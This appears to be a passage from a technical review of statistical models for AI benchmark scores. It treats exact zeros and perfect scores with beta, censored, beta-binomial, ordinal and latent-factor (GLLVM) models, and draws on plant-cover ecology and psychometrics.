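Zopluoglu and Lockwood (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Item Response Theory Models for Mixed Discrete-Continuous Responses*, tried these models on an online English test in which people type a sentence that they hear. As in a table of benchmark scores, the data were sparse and many scores were at the maximum. Most people had answered six of the 2,738 items, no two people had taken the same set, and 47% of the nearly 1.8 million responses were perfect. Compared with predicting the average, the beta version reduced squared prediction error on unseen responses by 14.4%, and the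 version based on Samejima's continuous response model reduced it by 11.4%.

Only 0.03% of the responses were zeros, about one for every five items, so the prior must have largely determined the lower cutpoint for most items. The same would happen with benchmarks, which have far fewer scores each than the roughly 650 responses per item here. By default, Molenaar's software adds a parameter for zeros or ones only to items that have some. This is convenient for describing existing data but risky for forecasting. If no AI model has yet achieved a perfect score on a benchmark, the fitted model will assign a perfect score zero probability, however strong the next AI model is. Kubinec suggests informative priors on the cutpoints when zeros and ones appear in some samples but not in others, and this would also work for benchmarks.

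Using a single slope is still an approximation, because the real chance of a perfect score rises much more steeply with capability than in the ordered beta model. Suppose an AI model with an expected score of 0.9 takes a 25-question test and answers each question independently, which gives it a 7% chance of a perfect score. If k₂ is set to match that figure, the ordered beta model gives an AI model with μ = 0.5 a 0.9% chance of a perfect score, when the true chance is one in 34 million.

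### Censoring a wider beta

Kosmidis and Zeileis produce zeros and ones by censoring, which means recording every value beyond a limit as the limit itself. They stretch the beta distribution to run from −u to 1+u, then record anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. With F for the cumulative beta distribution, the result is

P(y = 0) = F(u / (1+2u)),
P(y = 1) = 1 − F((1+u) / (1+2u)),
density for 0 < y < 1: f((y+u) / (1+2u)) / (1+2u).

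This is called the extended-support beta distribution. For example, if the original beta distribution is flat and u is 0.1, the stretched version is flat from −0.1 to 1.1, so scores of 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.1/1.2, or 8.3%.

The Smithson–Verkuilen shift also amounts to stretching the beta distribution, but without censoring. The shift assigns a perfect score the stretched distribution's density at 1, whereas censoring assigns it all the probability beyond 1. The censored model is therefore a proper probability distribution for scores from 0 to 1. It also lets the analyst estimate the amount of stretching instead of deriving it from the sample size.

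This account suits a test of ability. Kosmidis and Zeileis say that a perfect reading score means the child was able enough to complete every task, and a harder test might have revealed greater ability. A hurdle model would put that child in a separate category from one who made a single mistake.

Censoring adds only one parameter, u, but u is hard to estimate because the distribution approaches a censored normal distribution as u grows, and the beta and normal curves can look alike over much of the range. Kosmidis and Zeileis therefore let u follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, which pulls the estimate towards the ordinary beta model. The same u also applies at both ends, which is a drawback for benchmarks because a saturated one may have many ones and no zeros. *A continuous item response model using a censored normal distribution* uses the normal version instead, as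 a computationally efficient alternative to the approach of Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán.

### Counting right answers

None of these repairs is necessary when the analyst knows how many questions a benchmark has. The data are then counts, and getting k out of n questions right is an ordinary event even when k is 0 or n. If answers are independent, the binomial distribution gives

P(k) = (n choose k) μ^k (1−μ)^(n−k),

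so a perfect score has probability μ^n and a zero has probability (1−μ)^n.

The binomial distribution has no precision parameter, so it cannot represent scatter beyond question sampling. The beta-binomial distribution adds one. It first draws the AI model's success rate on the benchmark from a beta distribution with mean μ and precision φ, and then draws the number of right answers from a binomial distribution with that rate. Writing B for the beta function,

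P(k) = (n choose k) B(k + μφ, n − k + (1−μ)φ) / B(μφ, (1−μ)φ).

The beta-binomial model needs no more parameters than the plain beta model. The variance of the score k/n is μ(1−μ)(φ + n) / (n(φ + 1)), which approaches the beta variance as the number of questions n grows.

The beta-binomial also shows what a perfect score is worth on tests of different lengths. The comparison below again sets μ = 0.99 against μ = 0.9, with φ = 24 wherever precision plays a part:

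| Treatment of the perfect score | Factor in favour of μ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Clipped, ε = 0.01 | 8 |
| Clipped, ε = 0.001 | 1,200 |
| Clipped, ε = 0.0001 | 177,000 |
| Ordered beta, any cutpoint | at most 11 |
| Binomial, 25 questions | 11 |
| Beta-binomial, 25 questions | 5 |
| Beta-binomial, 500 questions | 920 |

Clipping at 0.001 is nearly right for a 500-question benchmark but exaggerates the evidence more than 200-fold for a 25-question one. In this example, the best ε for a long test is about 0.6/n, or slightly more than half a question, so analysts who must clip should at least choose ε separately for each benchmark. If the beta-binomial is right, the ordered beta model understates the evidence from a 500-question benchmark, because its limit of 11 is far too low.

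Precision also affects how well an analyst can identify structural zeros. If answers are independent, an AI model with a 2% success rate would almost never score 0 on 500 questions. With φ = 24, a model with an expected success rate of 2% does so 22% of the time, because its success rate on a particular benchmark can be well below 2%. In the earlier example, this lowers the probability that such a zero is structural from above 99.9% to 33%. An analyst who ignores the extra scatter will therefore conclude too readily that an AI model cannot do the task at all.

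Korhonen and colleagues note that an ecological model for counts of pins touching each plant cannot account for structural zeros. Adding a probability π solves this and makes the model zero-inflated in the strict sense, because the beta-binomial already produces some zeros. A more practical obstacle to using counts is that published scores are often not simple counts, since some give partial credit and others are averages over several runs on the same questions. Rounding to whole percentages also turns 499 right answers out of 500 into a reported score of 1.

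### Which account fits benchmarks

A single process is the more convincing explanation for perfect and near-perfect scores. On a 500-question benchmark, AI models that score 499 and 500 differ by only one question, so a statistical model should treat their results as similar. Ordered beta, censored beta and beta-binomial models all do so. The main exception is an AI model that saw the answers during training, since it could get a perfect score without the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

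Scores of 0 have more varied causes. On a hard benchmark with open-ended answers, most zeros probably come from AI models that are too weak, which again suggests a single process. Structural zeros also occur, but they are easier to identify than in plant data because developers usually document which inputs their AI models accept. If an AI model cannot read images, the analyst knows this before seeing its score and can leave the cell empty or include the limitation in an equation for zeros.

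A full hurdle model is therefore less needed for benchmarks than for vegetation surveys, where the reasons for a species' absence are often unknown. For those surveys, Korhonen and colleagues found that the hurdle beta model was generally the most accurate at recovering the factors. For benchmarks, a beta-binomial model is the natural first choice when the number of questions is available, and an ordered or censored beta model is the fallback for scores that are not counts.

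## Treating scores as ordered classes

Another way to deal with exact 0s and 1s is to sort the scores into ordered classes and model only which class each score falls into. A 0 then belongs to the lowest class and a 1 to the highest, and neither needs special treatment. These models, called ordinal models, use the order of the classes but not the distances between them, so they make weaker assumptions but lose detail.

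### Cutpoints on a hidden scale

The most common ordinal model is the cumulative logit model. It assumes that a hidden continuous response lies behind each class:

z = η + e.

The linear predictor η is the slope times capability, αC, and e is noise with a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Cutpoints c₁ < c₂ < … divide the hidden scale into classes. As *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains, K classes need K − 1 cutpoints, which need not be evenly spaced. A score falls in class k or lower when z is below c_k, so

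P(Y ≤ k) = σ(c_k − η),
P(Y = k) = σ(c_k − η) − σ(c_(k−1) − η).

In the second line, the first term is 1 for the highest class and the second term is 0 for the lowest.

Suppose a benchmark has cutpoints at −1, 0, 1.5 and 3, and an AI model has a linear predictor of 1. The cumulative probabilities are σ(−2) = 0.119, σ(−1) = 0.269, σ(0.5) = 0.622 and σ(2) = 0.881. The differences between them give the class probabilities, shown here next to those of a stronger AI model:

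| Class | Score | Probability, η = 1 | Probability, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.150 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.354 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| 5 | above 0.95 | 0.119 | 0.269 |

In the ordinal model, the slope also reflects how closely a benchmark's scores follow capability, which the beta model represents with a separate parameter, the precision φ. Because the noise in z always has a standard deviation of 1.81, a benchmark whose scores follow capability closely gets a steep slope, even if its expected score rises slowly.

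Psychometricians call the same structure the graded response model. Samejima (1969) wanted to learn more from long reasoning problems by grading how far people got, as described in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*. In the logistic version, the chance of reaching grade x or higher is σ(α(θ − b_x)), apart from a scaling constant, where θ is ability and b_x is the ability at which that chance is one half. A cutpoint is therefore α times b_x. All grades of a problem share the slope α because Samejima assumed that the problem requires the same kind of thinking throughout.

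One of Samejima's examples resembles a small benchmark. In it, 883 junior high school students near Tokyo had to discover a rule and use it to classify 18 figures. Of these students, 392 classified all 18 correctly, 67 got 17, 20 got 16 and 404 got fewer. Samejima treated these groups as four classes. With ability scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the estimated boundaries were −0.148 for reaching 16, −0.067 for reaching 17 and 0.188 for reaching 18. The step from 17 to 18 therefore corresponded to about three times as large an increase in ability as the step from 16 to 17.

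### What order protects against

A beta model with a logistic link fixes in advance how much capability each increase in expected score represents, up to the benchmark's slope. An ordinal model with separate cutpoints for each benchmark estimates this from the data. The difference matters on a four-option test where guessing scores 0.25 and errors in the answer key limit scores to 0.95. The midpoint of the attainable range is then 0.60, but the logistic curve has its midpoint at 0.50. In the ordinal model, the floor and ceiling only move the cutpoints, because they don't change the order of the expected scores.

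Guessing still adds noise, which affects where the class boundaries should go. On such a test with 100 questions, scores from pure guessing have a standard deviation of 0.043. A boundary at 0.25, as in the table above, would split AI models that only guess into two classes at random, while a boundary near 0.35 would keep nearly all of them in one class.

### What the classes discard

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. In the cumulative logit model, the information that a class provides about capability is

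α²(1 − Σp_k³) / 3,

where p_k are the class probabilities. With infinitely many narrow classes it would be α²/3, so 1 − Σp_k³ is the share that the classes retain. The five classes in the worked example retain 93% at η = 1, and two equally likely classes would retain 75%. Samejima proved that splitting a class never reduces the information. But when an AI model has a 97% chance of landing in the top class, only about 9% remains.

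Sorting scores into classes loses the most information on precise benchmarks. Consider an AI model with an expected score of 0.625, in the middle of the class from 0.50 to 0.75. If its scores follow a beta distribution with a precision of 24, they fall outside that class 20% of the time. If they vary only because 500 questions are drawn at random, their standard deviation is 0.022 and they almost always fall inside it. Two AI models that reliably score 0.55 and 0.70 then look identical on this benchmark, because both are in the same class.

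Ecologists have reached different conclusions about how much information is lost by using classes. Irvine, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Cohesive framework for modeling plant cover class data*, found little loss in simulations, whereas Korhonen and colleagues found a noticeable loss in some simulations with few zeros. Field workers often judge plant cover by eye, so classes probably lose less information there than they would with scores from a long, carefully run test.

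The analyst also chooses the class boundaries. Korhonen and colleagues used seven classes for their real data, with three at or below 0.05 and only one above 0.7, and expected the choice of boundaries to affect performance. That scheme suits rare plants, but saturated benchmarks need narrow classes near the top of the scale.

An analyst can avoid choosing boundaries by making every distinct score its own class. *Asymptotic Properties for Cumulative Probability Models for Continuous Outcomes* (2022) describes how ordinal regression methods can fit such a model. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026) reports that in simulations these models were robust to moderate errors in the link function and could handle outliers and mixtures of continuous and discrete values. But these models use observed predictors, whereas capability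 is unobserved. A benchmark with 35 distinct scores would also need 34 cutpoints, and only the AI models' ranking on it would help estimate their capabilities.

### Shared or separate cutpoints

Even five classes can be too many for a benchmark with few results. Korhonen and colleagues note that with separate cutpoints, each species needs at least one observation in every class. If a middle class is empty, the best-fitting cutpoints on either side of it coincide, and if the top class is empty, the best-fitting top cutpoint is infinite. With 20 results drawn from the η = 1 column above, at least one class would be empty 19% of the time. On a saturated benchmark, the lower classes may stay empty no matter how many AI models are tested. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) assembled scores on 64 benchmarks, 14 of which have 20 results or fewer.

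The alternative is to use the same cutpoints for all benchmarks and give each its own difficulty:

P(Y ≤ k) = σ(c_k − α(C − D)).

For the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues analysed, a five-class model with separate cutpoints for each benchmark would require 190 benchmark parameters. Shared cutpoints would reduce this to about 80, and data from the other benchmarks could be used to estimate the cutpoints for a benchmark with an empty class.

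Shared cutpoints bring back some of the assumptions that ordinal models are meant to avoid. They imply that the class boundaries have the same relative spacing on a four-option test as on one with open-ended answers. They also tie a benchmark's precision to the range of capability it covers. The gap between the second and third cutpoints is (c₃ − c₂)/α in units of capability, so a benchmark with a steep slope α must cover a narrow range. A long benchmark with questions of very different difficulty can be precise over a wide range, which only separate cutpoints can represent.

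A compromise is to let each benchmark's cutpoints vary around common values, with a prior that pulls them closer to those values when the benchmark has few results. Analysts could also define the classes relative to each benchmark's guessing floor and known ceiling, which would make common cutpoints more plausible.

### The proportional-odds assumption

The odds of scoring above a cutpoint are the probability of doing so divided by the probability of not doing so. In the cumulative logit model they equal e^(η − c_k), so adding 1 to η multiplies them by 2.72 at every cutpoint. In the worked example, this raises the odds of scoring above the lowest class from 7.4 to 20.1 and the odds of reaching the highest class from 0.135 to 0.368. The multiplier is the same at every cutpoint because the model uses a single slope for all the cutpoints of a benchmark, which is called the proportional-odds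 assumption.

The proportional-odds assumption can fail near the ceiling when a test has faulty questions. If errors in the answer key hold the best AI models to about 0.95, luck largely determines which of them get past that boundary, and capability has much less effect on the odds there than at 0.50. The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction on a flawless test. On 25 questions with independent answers, raising the expected score from 0.50 to 0.73 multiplies the odds of getting more than half right by about 150 and the odds of a perfect score by about 13,000. Grouping scores of 23, 24 and 25 into one class lowers the second figure to about 2,100, still far above the 150 that proportional odds would require.

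Giving each cutpoint its own slope is the obvious remedy, but it can produce impossible probabilities, as *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (2025) warns. Suppose that for an AI model with capability C, the log-odds of scoring above 0.50 are C and the log-odds of scoring above 0.95 are 2C − 3. When C exceeds 3, these equations imply that the AI model is more likely to score above 0.95 than above 0.50. If the data contain no AI models that capable, the fault appears only when someone forecasts scores for such models. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) acknowledges that proportional-odds models often fit badly, but argues for alternatives with fewer parameters than a full set of separate slopes.

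### A beta variable beneath the classes

Ecologists have another option, because the boundaries of their cover classes are known percentages. Irvine and Rodhouse (2019), in *Solving the Midpoint Melee*, describe a scheme that runs from 0% through "above 0 to 5%" and "above 5 to 25%" up to "above 95%". They criticise the common practice of replacing each class with its midpoint and running a linear regression. They suspect biologists avoid cumulative models because they want to know about average cover, not the odds of moving up a class.

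Irvine, Rodhouse and Keren (2016), in *Extending ordinal regression with a latent zero-augmented beta distribution*, proposed an ordinal beta hurdle model, which places a beta variable beneath the classes. With known boundaries t₀ = 0 < t₁ < … and cumulative beta distribution F, it can be written as

P(Y = 0) = ρ,
P(t_(k−1) < y ≤ t_k) = (1 − ρ)[F(t_k; μ, φ) − F(t_(k−1); μ, φ)].

The model has no cutpoints to estimate, so an empty class causes no difficulty. μ is the average cover where the plant is present, and ρ has its own equation, as in other hurdle models. *Trends in plant cover derived from vegetation plot data* (van Strien, Irvine and Retel, 2024) applies the approach to long-term records and reports 64 species with a trend in cover but no detectable trend in occurrence.

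On vegetation data, Irvine, Rodhouse and Keren found that hurdle and non-hurdle models led to substantially different conclusions. Their own model gave more precise estimates than cumulative logit models but predicted new data about as well. The extra precision comes at least partly from stronger assumptions, and the similar predictions are little evidence that those assumptions are right.

For benchmarks, a beta variable with a logistic mean brings back the problem with guessing floors and faulty questions. It is most useful for rounded scores. A result reported as 100% to the nearest whole percent means a score of at least 0.995, which has an ordinary probability of 1 − F(0.995). With a precision of 24, that result is about 400 times as likely if the expected score is 0.99 as it is if the expected score is 0.9. Because the rounding rule sets the boundary, the analyst doesn't have to choose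 an ε.

### Ordinal models for AI benchmarks

There appears to be no published ordinal model of AI models' scores on whole benchmarks. The existing applications deal with individual answers or ratings. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses an ordered logistic model for grades such as incorrect, partially correct and fully correct. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the graded response model to ratings by AI judges, treating different versions of the judge's prompt as the items. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) also relies on order, but it uses the Plackett–Luce model to rank AI models from pairwise comparisons on individual samples.

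The most similar analysis of whole-benchmark scores is Zhu's, which applies Samejima's later model for continuous scores to 4,605 scores from 782 AI models. Zhu clipped exact 0s and 1s by 0.001 and gave all benchmarks the same noise on the logit scale. A beta likelihood had no maximum on these data. One likely reason is that when a benchmark has few scores, a curve can pass exactly through them, and the density at those scores then grows without limit as φ increases. An ordinal likelihood is a product of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. Its slopes can still grow without limit, though, when every AI model in a higher class has a higher estimated capability than every AI model in the classes below.

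An ordinal fit to such a table would therefore need priors on the slopes as well as partly shared cutpoints. The analyst should set the class boundaries before fitting, then repeat the fit with different ones. A beta model also gives a probability for each class, so the analyst could compare how well the two models predict the classes of held-out scores. If the ordinal model did no better, there would be little reason to discard the detail in the original scores.

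Even a successful fit would be better evidence for the ranking of AI models than for the distances between them, because the estimated distances depend on the assumed logistic noise. Those distances can affect other estimates, such as Zhu's price index. Dropping six benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of AI models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated yearly fall in the log price of AI, at constant capability, by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of three treatments of measurement error.

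## Joint models for many scores at once

The beta, ordered beta and ordinal models each describe the scores on one benchmark, given the AI models' capabilities. Fitting a generalized linear latent variable model (GLLVM) to all the benchmarks together also estimates the capabilities, as latent factors shared by every benchmark.

### The equations

For AI model i and benchmark j, a GLLVM sets

g(μ_ij) = β_j + x_i·b_j + u_i·λ_j, with u_i ~ N(0, I).

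μ_ij is the expected score, and g is the link function, usually the logit. β_j is the intercept for benchmark j. x_i contains the covariates recorded for the AI model, such as its release date, and b_j contains their effects on benchmark j. u_i contains the AI model's values on the factors, and λ_j contains the benchmark's loadings on them. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each factor has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across AI models, independently of the other factors.

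With one factor and no covariates, this is the logistic curve again. Since α(C − D) = αC − αD, the loading is the slope α and the intercept is −αD.

Covariates change what the factors mean. If release date is a covariate, the factor describes only the variation that release date doesn't explain, so it compares an AI model with others of its time. Korhonen and colleagues found that Finnish peatland sites clustered clearly by peatland type on two factors, and they note that the clusters would disappear if peatland type were a covariate.

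Ecologists often add a row effect, which raises or lowers every species at a site by the same amount, when they care about which species grow there rather than how much grows in total. A row effect would be harmful in a benchmark model because it acts as a factor with equal loadings on every benchmark, so it would absorb most of what researchers mean by general capability. The other factors would then describe only strengths and weaknesses relative to that general level.

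The other main assumption is that scores are independent once the factors are known:

f(y_i | u_i) = Π_j f(y_ij | u_i).

All correlation between benchmarks must then come from shared factors or covariates, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. For 38 benchmarks, an unrestricted covariance matrix has 741 distinct entries, while a two-factor model has only 75 free loadings. The distributions in the product can also differ, so an analyst could model counts of correct answers for some benchmarks and use an ordered beta model for the rest.

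Empty cells drop out of the product. This is harmless if scores are missing at random, meaning that whether a cell is empty may depend on the observed scores but not on the missing score itself. If developers withhold poor results, the assumption fails, and the fitted factors will tend to overstate the capability of their AI models. Theory offers limited help even when the assumption holds. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which uses language models' right and wrong answers as an example, explains that the theory of inference with missing data is much less developed for non-linear factor models than for linear ones.

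### Shift, scale, sign and rotation

Different values of the factors and loadings can give exactly the same expected scores. No amount of data will remove this ambiguity, so the analyst has to choose among these values by convention.

As with the single logistic curve, the zero point and unit of each factor's scale are arbitrary. A GLLVM fixes both by giving each factor a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Epoch AI instead makes the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, which works equally well.

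The factor's sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the factor and its loadings leaves their product unchanged. Unless the analyst fixes the sign, the strongest AI models may receive the lowest factor values. With one factor, it is enough to require a positive loading on any one benchmark on which more capable models clearly score higher.

Rotation arises only with two or more factors, and it matters more for interpretation. Suppose an AI model has values of 2 and 1 on factors that an analyst has named mathematics and coding, and a benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the same factors. The factors contribute 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 to the linear predictor. Turning both axes by 45 degrees changes the AI model's values to 2.12 and −0.71 and the loadings to 0.99 and −0.14, but the contribution is still 2.2. The new axes look like overall strength and a preference for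 coding over mathematics, and they fit the scores as well as the original axes do.

*Fast, universal estimation of latent variable models using extended variational approximations* (Korhonen, Niku and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to set the loadings above the diagonal of the loading matrix to zero and make those on the diagonal positive. With two factors, the first benchmark in the table then loads only on the first factor. The constraint doesn't worsen the fit, but it makes the axes depend on the order of the columns, so interpreting the axes requires further argument. Requiring every loading to be positive is more natural for benchmarks, but it only narrows the range of possible rotations.

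### A one-factor estimate by hand

Suppose the benchmarks' parameters are already known. An AI model takes three benchmarks with slopes of 1, difficulties of 0, 2 and 4 and a precision φ of 24, and it scores 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20. Each score gives its own estimate of capability, the difficulty plus the logit of the score:

| Difficulty | Score y | Capability estimate | y(1 − y) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
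| 0 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.85 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.61 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Each standard error is the score's standard deviation divided by the rate at which the expected score rises with capability. The standard deviation under the beta distribution is √(μ(1−μ)/25), and the rate for a curve with a slope of 1 is μ(1−μ). The standard error is therefore 1/√(25μ(1−μ)), with the observed score used for μ.

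The best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared standard error, which here is proportional to μ(1−μ):

(0.0475 × 2.94 + 0.21 × 2.85 + 0.16 × 2.61) / 0.4175 = 2.77.

The combined standard error is 1/√(25 × 0.4175), or 0.31. The near-perfect score contributes only 11% of the weight. If the slopes differed, each weight would also include the square of its slope. Maximising the exact beta likelihood gives 2.73 with a standard error of 0.29, so the shortcut is accurate enough for a hand check.

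A GLLVM also uses the factor's normal distribution when it estimates an AI model's capability. If capabilities had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, that distribution would act like a fourth estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate would fall slightly, from 2.77 to 2.61, but the estimate for an AI model with only the score of 0.95 would fall from 2.94 to 2.06. The less evidence an AI model has, the closer its estimate moves to the average. This adjustment is sensible for typical AI models, but it is misleading for an exceptional one with few scores.

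### Fitting when nothing is known in advance

In practice the difficulties, slopes and precisions are unknown too. The likelihood of those parameters has to take account of every value that each AI model's factors might have:

L = Π_i ∫ [Π_j f(y_ij | u)] N(u; 0, I) du.

When the responses are normal and the link is the identity, the integral has an exact solution, which is one reason linear factor analysis is so easy. The integral has no exact solution with beta responses and a logistic link, and fitting methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

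The direct way to compute the integral is to add up the integrand at a grid of points. With 15 points per factor, each step of the fit takes 15 evaluations per AI model for one factor and 50,625 for four. *Approximate likelihood inference in generalized linear latent variable models* (2015) explains that even adaptive versions, which place the points where they matter most, become infeasible with many factors.

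The Laplace approximation avoids the grid. For each AI model, it finds the factor value where the integrand peaks, fits a normal curve with the same height and curvature there, and takes the area under that curve as the integral. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of responses, so the approximation is more reliable for a site with 240 species than for an AI model with seven scores.

Variational methods replace the unknown distribution of each AI model's factors, given its scores, with a normal distribution q that has mean a_i and covariance A_i. They then maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

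log L ≥ E_q[log f(y | u)] + E_q[log(N(u; 0, I) / q(u))].

The closer q is to the true distribution, the tighter the bound. For beta responses, the first expectation again has no exact formula, so Korhonen and colleagues (2021) replace log f(y | u) with a quadratic approximation around a_i. Their extended variational approximation works for almost any distribution and link function, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

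They tested it on simulated tables with 48 species and between 50 and 260 sites. For beta data, it was about as accurate as the Laplace approximation and much faster. With yes-or-no data, a logistic link and 50 sites, the typical error in the estimated effect of water acidity was 1.0, compared with 17.5 for Laplace, and the average fit took about one second instead of 47. The beta simulations used precisions between 1 and 3, so their data were probably much noisier than most benchmark scores.

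The extended approximation can also break down. With one factor, the part of its objective that depends on the variance A is

½(H − 1)A + ½ log A,

where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood at a_i. Normally H is negative, and the best A is 1/(1 − H). In the three-benchmark example H is about −10.4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. But when scores lie far from their expected values, H can be positive under a beta model, and if it exceeds 1 the objective grows without limit as A increases.

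Something like this probably happened in the gllvm documentation. The printed log-likelihood for the ordered beta fit to the seaweed data is 62,929,215, or about 34,000 per cell, which no usable beta density could produce. An analyst who looked only at the resulting plot would not notice the problem.

Monte Carlo methods use random draws instead of a formula. In Monte Carlo expectation–maximization, the computer draws plausible factor values for each AI model under the current parameters, updates the parameters to fit those draws, and repeats. More draws bring the result closer to the exact answer but make each step slower.

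Full Bayesian fitting also treats the benchmark parameters as unknown and gives them probability distributions. A Markov chain sampler draws all the factors and parameters together, so it does not need to evaluate the integral. The spread of the draws for one AI model's capability then includes uncertainty about how hard the benchmarks are. The basic variational covariance A_i omits this uncertainty and is usually too small, although the 2021 paper gives a correction.

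Sampling is slow. Epoch AI found that its one-factor beta model needed about 12,000 draws per chain with standard settings, because capabilities, difficulties and slopes were strongly correlated. After a short pilot run to estimate those correlations, 1,000 draws were enough. Ecologists have good reason to prefer fast approximations for tables with hundreds of fully recorded species. But a benchmark table with one or two thousand scores is small enough to sample properly, and the approximations are least reliable for its short rows.

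Ready-made software is still useful for a first look. *Efficient estimation of generalized linear latent variable models* (Niku, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) supplied efficient implementations of approximations that had been mainly theoretical. *One Toolbox, Many Tools* (Rugstad, van der Veen and colleagues, 2026) describes gllvm as the richest package for community ecology and Hmsc as the other main one. *gllvm 2.0* (Korhonen, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists newer features that include support for responses of exactly 0% and 100%, prediction intervals and support for data missing at random.

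### How the response models compare on plant cover

The best comparison of these response models is a 2024 study by Korhonen and colleagues, who tested how well each recovers the factors when a table contains many zeros. They simulated tables of 180 sites and 240 species with two factors, generating 1,500 datasets from the ordered beta model and 1,500 from the hurdle beta model. The average share of zeros ranged from 10% to 90%, while the share of ones stayed at 5%.

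They fitted five GLLVMs to each dataset: a beta model on shifted scores, a hurdle beta model, an ordered beta model, an ordinal model with shared cutpoints, and a yes-or-no model that used only whether a species was present. They also ran non-metric multidimensional scaling, a traditional method that maps sites so that those with similar species lie close together, without a model of the data.

The Procrustes error measured how closely the estimated factor values matched the true ones. It is the difference that remains after rotating, reflecting and rescaling one set to fit the other as well as possible, so methods are not penalized for using different axes.

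The traditional method did worst overall. Among the GLLVMs, the beta model on shifted scores did worst, especially when the hurdle model had generated the data and zeros were common. Shifting moves all the zeros to the same value near the edge, and a single beta curve must fit both those zeros and the ordinary scores. The presence-or-absence model improved as zeros became more common, because the amounts held less of the information.

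The ordinal model was nearly as accurate as the hurdle and ordered beta models on data generated from the ordered beta model. On data generated from the hurdle model, it was clearly less accurate than the other two when there were few zeros, because grouping the many intermediate values into classes discarded detail. With more zeros, the two beta-based models became less accurate, while the ordinal model's accuracy changed little.

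The hurdle model was generally the most accurate. Korhonen and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility and to its being the true model in one of the setups. It probably also helped that, in that setup, they drew each species' loadings for zeros, ones and intermediate values independently, from −2 to 2. Whether a species was present therefore gave information about the factors that its amount did not, and only the hurdle model could use both in full. But in such data, a factor that raises a species' cover where it grows is equally likely to make the species absent more often or less often. That may be realistic for a plant, but for capability, Kubinec's objection to hurdle models applies.

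Korhonen and colleagues then tested the models on four real datasets. Two came from the Californian kelp forest survey that the gllvm documentation also uses, one for seaweeds and one for invertebrates. For these, they fitted the models to data from 2000 to 2017 and predicted 2018 to 2020. The other two covered vascular plants and mosses at 151 Finnish peatland sites, where they fitted the models to data from 2006 to 2021 and predicted 2022. Because the true factor values are unknown in real data, they judged each model by how well it predicted the held-out records.

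The shifted beta model predicted the amount of cover worse than the hurdle and ordered beta models for rare species, and about as well for common ones. The hurdle and ordered beta models did not differ noticeably.

The study used two measures of how well each model predicted presence or absence. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen presence gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen absence. On this measure, the ordered beta model was similar to the hurdle and presence-or-absence models. The second is the difference between the average predicted probabilities for presences and absences. On this measure, the hurdle model was close to the presence-or-absence model, while the ordered beta model was closer to the ordinal model, which did worst. The ordered beta model therefore ranked the cases well but separated their probabilities less sharply, probably because it uses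 one equation for both presence and amount.

### Does the result carry over to benchmarks?

The tables differ greatly in how much they record about each row:

| Table | Rows × columns | Cells filled | Values per row | Values per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated plant cover, Korhonen and colleagues | 180 × 240 | 100% | 240 | 180 |
| AI scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133 | 23% | 31 | 20 |
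| AI scores, Ho and colleagues | 179 × 38 | 19% | 7 | 35 |

In the worked example, three benchmarks gave a standard error of 0.31. If each score were equally informative, seven benchmarks would give 0.20 and 240 would give 0.03. The plant study therefore tested factor recovery under conditions that benchmark analysts never have, and its data also had no empty cells.

Short columns are a particular problem for the winning hurdle model, which has ten parameters per column when there are two factors. The simulated plant tables had 18 values per parameter, but the table used by Ho and colleagues would have only about 3.5. An ordered beta model needs six parameters per column, and the gllvm documentation shows how to reduce this further for sparse data. Four of the 42 seaweeds in its example occur on only two transects, so the model gives all species the same precision. The data also contain no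 ones, so the model fixes the upper cutpoints at a value too high to affect the fit. Sharing one precision would be crude for benchmarks, which differ in length and in how consistently developers run them. A prior that pulls the precisions towards a common value would be better.

The study focuses on zeros, but its results are also relevant to perfect scores. Replacing every score y with 1 − y turns ones into zeros, and the shifted beta and ordered beta models work the same way after the swap. A table with many perfect scores therefore poses the same problem as one with many absent species, and shifting the scores may also work poorly there.

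But on saturated benchmarks, the best AI models more often score a little below 1, for example around 0.95, than exactly 1, because some of the questions are faulty. A hurdle or ordered beta model treats these as ordinary intermediate scores. Because the logistic curve approaches 1 as capability increases, fitting it to scores that level off lower distorts the slope or the difficulty. Of the five GLLVMs in the study, only an ordinal model with separate cutpoints could have accommodated such a ceiling, and Korhonen and colleagues used shared cutpoints in their simulations. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* sets a guessing floor for each benchmark but no ceiling, and suggests adding one so that the model doesn't attribute saturation to extreme difficulty.

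Sparse data made the rotation problem harder to solve in the same analysis. Although all loadings had to be positive, the runs agreed on the axes only with two added assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every factor, and that new releases in a family of AI models tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 AI models differently on the factor for long practical tasks, but fit the data equally well.

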